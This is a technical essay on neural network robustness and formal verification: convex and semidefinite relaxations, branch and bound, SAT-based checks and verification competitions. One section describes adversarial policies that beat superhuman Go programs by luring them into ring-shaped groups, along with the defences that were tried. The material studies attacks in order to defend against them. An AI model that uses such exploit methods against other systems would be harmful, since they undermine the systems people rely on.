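Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues partly remove the limit on size by applying the same idea to graphs. They train an ensemble on templates for a single node, then use it at every node of a graph neural network. Each node updates its bits, rounds them and sends some to its neighbours. Since all nodes follow the same rules, a larger graph doesn't need a larger network.

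Their main theorem covers every algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages in rounds, if each node has a limited number of neighbours and limited memory. They also write out templates for four well-known algorithms. One spreads a message through a graph of any size. The other three, breadth-first search, depth-first search and the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, give every node its own number, so with l-bit numbers they can handle at most 2ˡ − 1 nodes.

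The theory still assumes infinite width and large ensembles, so Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could train networks only for spreading a message. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100 per cent as they added networks to the ensemble, and this took far fewer networks than the theory requires. For the three other algorithms, they checked that the templates are correct but did not train a network on them.

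## Proving robustness with linear and semidefinite relaxations

People can write out a correct procedure for addition but not for most tasks that networks perform, so developers judge these networks by their results. Good results can hide a serious fault, as researchers found with programs that play the board game Go far better than any human.

### Go programs and circular groups

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits,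 which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing it. It otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

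A player captures a group of connected stones by filling its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group. Liberties can be counted exactly by listing the distinct points. In comments on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, says he suspects that the network learned a simpler method. In each layer of KataGo's convolutional network, a point receives information only from its neighbours, so each stone could add its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum on. This gives the right count in a tree-shaped group, where the totals stop at the ends, but in a ring they keep circulating, so three liberties could count as six after two laps. Wu estimates that large rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would rarely penalise the mistake.

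Some evidence supports this account. Wu found that KataGo judged positions correctly after an edit that broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The network's activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

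Other evidence fits the counting explanation less well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can pass information across the whole board in one layer. It had the same weakness, so convolutions are not the cause. A transformer could still learn the same wrong count, since large rings are presumably just as rare in its training games. KataGo also kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on old ones, whereas a corrected counting rule should handle them all. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation but had no direct confirmation, and nobody has yet found the count in the weights. The evidence that rings trigger the error is much stronger than the evidence for any particular counting rule.

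Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and each time trained a new adversary against the defended program:

| Defended program | Adversary's wins | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on more such positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

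All these adversaries used rings. The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, and the new adversary's win rate fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. After the nine rounds, another adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. An adversary exploiting this fault won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. A system's success against every known adversary is therefore weak evidence that it will beat a new one.

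### Robustness as an optimisation problem

Robustness verification tries to rule out all attacks of a given kind at once. For an image classifier, the usual claim is that no image within a certain distance of a given one gets a different label. For example, every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The verifier looks for the smallest lead that the right label's score can have over any other label's score in this region. It doesn't need the exact minimum, because any positive lower bound proves that no attack within the region can succeed.

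In a ReLU network, the exact problem is an integer program. Suppose a ReLU receives z and outputs y, and z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is off or on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These inequalities force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1. A ReLU needs no such variable if its input cannot change sign within the region. With 50 ReLUs that do need one, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of off and on.

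Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Their proof builds logical formulas out of ReLUs. For inputs of 0 and 1, the clause "a, or not b, or c" has the value 1 − ReLU(b − a − c), which is 0 only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A network can add all the clause values, and extra ReLUs can rule out fractional inputs. Proving that the total never reaches the number of clauses is the same as proving that no assignment satisfies the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extends the construction to generate 96 test problems for verifiers.

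### The triangle relaxation

Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the integer program into a linear program. Eliminating a then leaves one upper limit on the output:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this allows every point in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower sides.

The triangle can be too loose even for a tiny network. Consider

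f(x) = ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(2x)

for x between −1 and 1. The two terms always cancel, so f is 0 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the first triangle allows an output as high as ½, while the second still allows 0. The linear program therefore allows f = ½, and this is its maximum. By symmetry, its minimum is −½. If the right label led by 0.4 and f were added to a rival's score, the linear program could not prove that the label was safe.

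Large networks have too many neurons for a general LP solver to be practical, so most verifiers use a faster method called linear bound propagation. It bounds each ReLU by one straight line from above and one from below, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. In the example, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. The lower line for ReLU(2x) can be 2αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. This gives

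f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of the right-hand side is 1, which is no better than using the range of each ReLU separately. With α = ½, the right-hand side is ½ for every x, the same as the linear program's bound. Verifiers find good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope gives a valid bound, so stopping early loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

### The convex relaxation barrier

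Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that for ReLU networks, none of the fast linear methods then in use can give a better bound than the linear program that relaxes every neuron to a triangle. To find out how good the best possible bounds are, they solved these linear programs exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time.

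The table shows results for three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is a percentage of test images. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so for two networks it could only narrow the true figure to a range.

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Attack finds an error | True figure, from the exact solver | Triangle LP cannot rule out an error |
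|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4–48.7 | 65.7 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3–34.4 | 61.6 |
| To tighten the linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best possible triangle bound leaves at least 27 per cent of the images unproved even though they are safe. This gap is much smaller for the last network because its training minimised a loss computed from the relaxation. Such training probably leaves fewer ReLUs that can switch within the region. The last network misread 4.1 per cent of unaltered digits, compared with 3.3 per cent for the one trained on attacked images. A network trained in the same way as the last one, but for larger changes of 0.3, misread 39 per cent of unaltered digits.

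### Relaxing neurons together

The triangle loses information because it bounds each neuron's output using only the sum of its inputs and the range of that sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by using the separate inputs as well. For the AND gate y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle allows y to be as high as ½ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, although the true output is 0. Adding the inequalities y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂, which hold for all inputs in this range, lowers the upper bound at that point to 0.

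Semidefinite relaxations can also capture how neurons depend on one another. In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang wrote the ReLU as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, which together force y to be either 0 or z. Then, as in the relaxation of Max-Cut, they replaced the products of variables with inner products of vectors.

When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the true maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it allows each ReLU to output 1.5. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. It treats the inputs as vectors of length at most 1, so the squared lengths of their sum and difference add up to at most 4, and the sum and difference cannot both have length 2. The triangle relaxation has no constraint that links the sum and difference in this way.

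For f, where the two ReLUs cancel, the basic semidefinite relaxation gives ½, the same bound as the triangle relaxation. With p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(2x), we can add the constraints (p − x)q ≥ 0 and p(q − 2x) ≥ 0, which hold because every factor is non-negative. These force q = 2p, so the bound becomes exactly 0. A multi-neuron relaxation also gives 0, using linear constraints on the pair (p, q) instead of on each neuron separately. Both approaches take a lot of computation. A full semidefinite relaxation has a matrix entry for every pair of neurons, and joint linear descriptions grow quickly with the number of neurons in a group.

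### Which functions have networks that are easy to certify

A network that always outputs 0 computes the same function as f, and even the crudest bounds certify it exactly. The tightness of a relaxation therefore depends on the network's weights, and a function that is hard to certify in one network may be easy to certify in another.

Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network closely approximates it and has interval bounds that come as close as desired to the function's true range on any box of inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds such a network or that the network is small enough to use.

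The triangle relaxation sometimes makes exact certification impossible, even for simple functions. The formula x + ReLU(y − x) gives the larger of two numbers exactly, but if both lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation allows an output of 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true value is 1. Baader, Vechev and two colleagues later showed that for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, the triangle bounds are too loose on some box of inputs.

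### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem removes the looseness. If the verifier considers x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, neither ReLU in f can switch within either half: both output 0 in the first, and they output x and 2x in the second. The linear program gives exactly 0 in each half, so one split completes the proof. In a larger network, branch and bound keeps splitting undecided ReLUs until every part has a positive bound or the search finds a counterexample. With exact arithmetic and enough time, this always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, but the number of parts can grow exponentially, as with Max-Cut.

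Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It optimises the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient ascent, includes each split's constraints when computing the bounds, and adds further inequalities called cutting planes. For smaller networks it also uses integer programming.

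Three programs settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The time limits for a whole benchmark totalled at most six hours, or less than two minutes per ACAS Xu problem on average. Salman and colleagues noted in 2019 that an early solver could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network this size, though this is harder than answering a single yes-or-no question. On 200 problems about image classifiers with 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties, found 33 counterexamples and left 40 unsettled. On 60 deliberately difficult problems, it settled 63 per cent.

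Verifiers can contain bugs. On the ACAS Xu problems, one program gave a single wrong answer, another gave three, and an unfinished one gave 46. The verification competition VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark that encodes 100 logical formulas as ReLU networks to expose such bugs. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the organisers know in advance which ones.

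### Circuits and SAT solvers

A logic gate network needs no relaxation after training, because its gates translate directly into logical clauses. For a gate c = a AND b, the clauses are "not c, or a", "not c, or b" and "c, or not a, or not b". A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, can then search for a counterexample to a given property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input.

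Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this method to test fairness over all possible inputs, not just in a region around one of them. Their networks made predictions about people from 7 to 16 features, such as age and occupation. They tested whether changing only a person's ethnicity, or only their gender, could change a prediction made with more than a certain confidence. Confidence is the winning class's share of the output gates that are on. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each version of the person, and any solution to it would be a pair that breaks the rule.

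The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. Every query took less than ten seconds for one of the largest networks, trained on criminal-justice data, and one of the smallest, trained on credit data. Kresse and colleagues then searched for the lowest confidence above which each network is fair, with a limit of eight hours. They succeeded for all networks on four of the five datasets. On the credit data, which had the most features, the search ran out of time for nearly all the networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

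SAT is NP-complete, so the worst case is no easier than for ReLU networks. In these tests, solving time depended most on the number of output gates. Adding more raised it substantially, whereas enlarging only the earlier layers had little effect. Kresse and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on ordinary networks for two of the same datasets, but warn that direct comparisons are difficult. In that earlier work, the verifier either found a counterexample or ran out of time, and never proved a network fair. Kresse and colleagues' largest circuits have 900 gates, whereas circuits that classify photographs can have millions.

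Binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, also translate into logical formulas. Each neuron checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs agree with its weights. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard built a SAT solver that handles such counting rules directly, and trained networks to suit it. They reported in 2020 that the solver verified binarised image classifiers hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact methods verified real-valued networks of the same design.

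### Proofs for real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Near 100,000,000, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas real arithmetic gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and software libraries.

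Jia and Rinard showed that these errors can invalidate proofs in practice. Their search method found inputs on which a network gives the wrong answer even though a complete verifier had declared the region safe. They also constructed networks whose weights cause an incomplete verifier to reach false conclusions.

Rounding has also made the competition hard to judge. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so a valid proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001 earned full points but could not count as evidence against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the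 network.

Verifiers can avoid the problem by loosening every bound enough to cover all possible rounding errors. A Boolean circuit has no such errors because its gates produce the same bits on every machine. Rounding errors can still affect the step that turns measurements into bits, since a value near the boundary between two categories may fall on either side.

### Deciding what to prove

A network can be provably robust and still give wrong answers. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. The property usually proved also covers only small changes to particular images, because nobody can write down a formula that identifies every picture of a cat. Proofs about modular addition or extracted controllers avoid this difficulty because the task defines the right answer for every input.

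Go has exact rules, but they give no practical test of whether a move is good. Tseng and colleagues therefore used the looser standards that a robust program should not make losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an adversary should need a large amount of training to beat it. Counting liberties would be easy to specify precisely, but KataGo outputs moves and estimates of who will win, so a verifier would first need to know where in the network the count is, if there is one.

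Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no efficient procedure can certify every well-behaved system over an unlimited range of inputs without also certifying some badly behaved ones. The argument relies partly on the NP-completeness of ReLU verification, which rules out a fast method for all networks if P ≠ NP, though particular networks can still have short proofs. Agarwal also assumes that an efficient verifier can only observe a system's outputs on finitely many inputs. The example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input is above a number θ, and no finite set of tests determines θ exactly. But a verifier that reads the weights, as bound propagation does, can look θ up.
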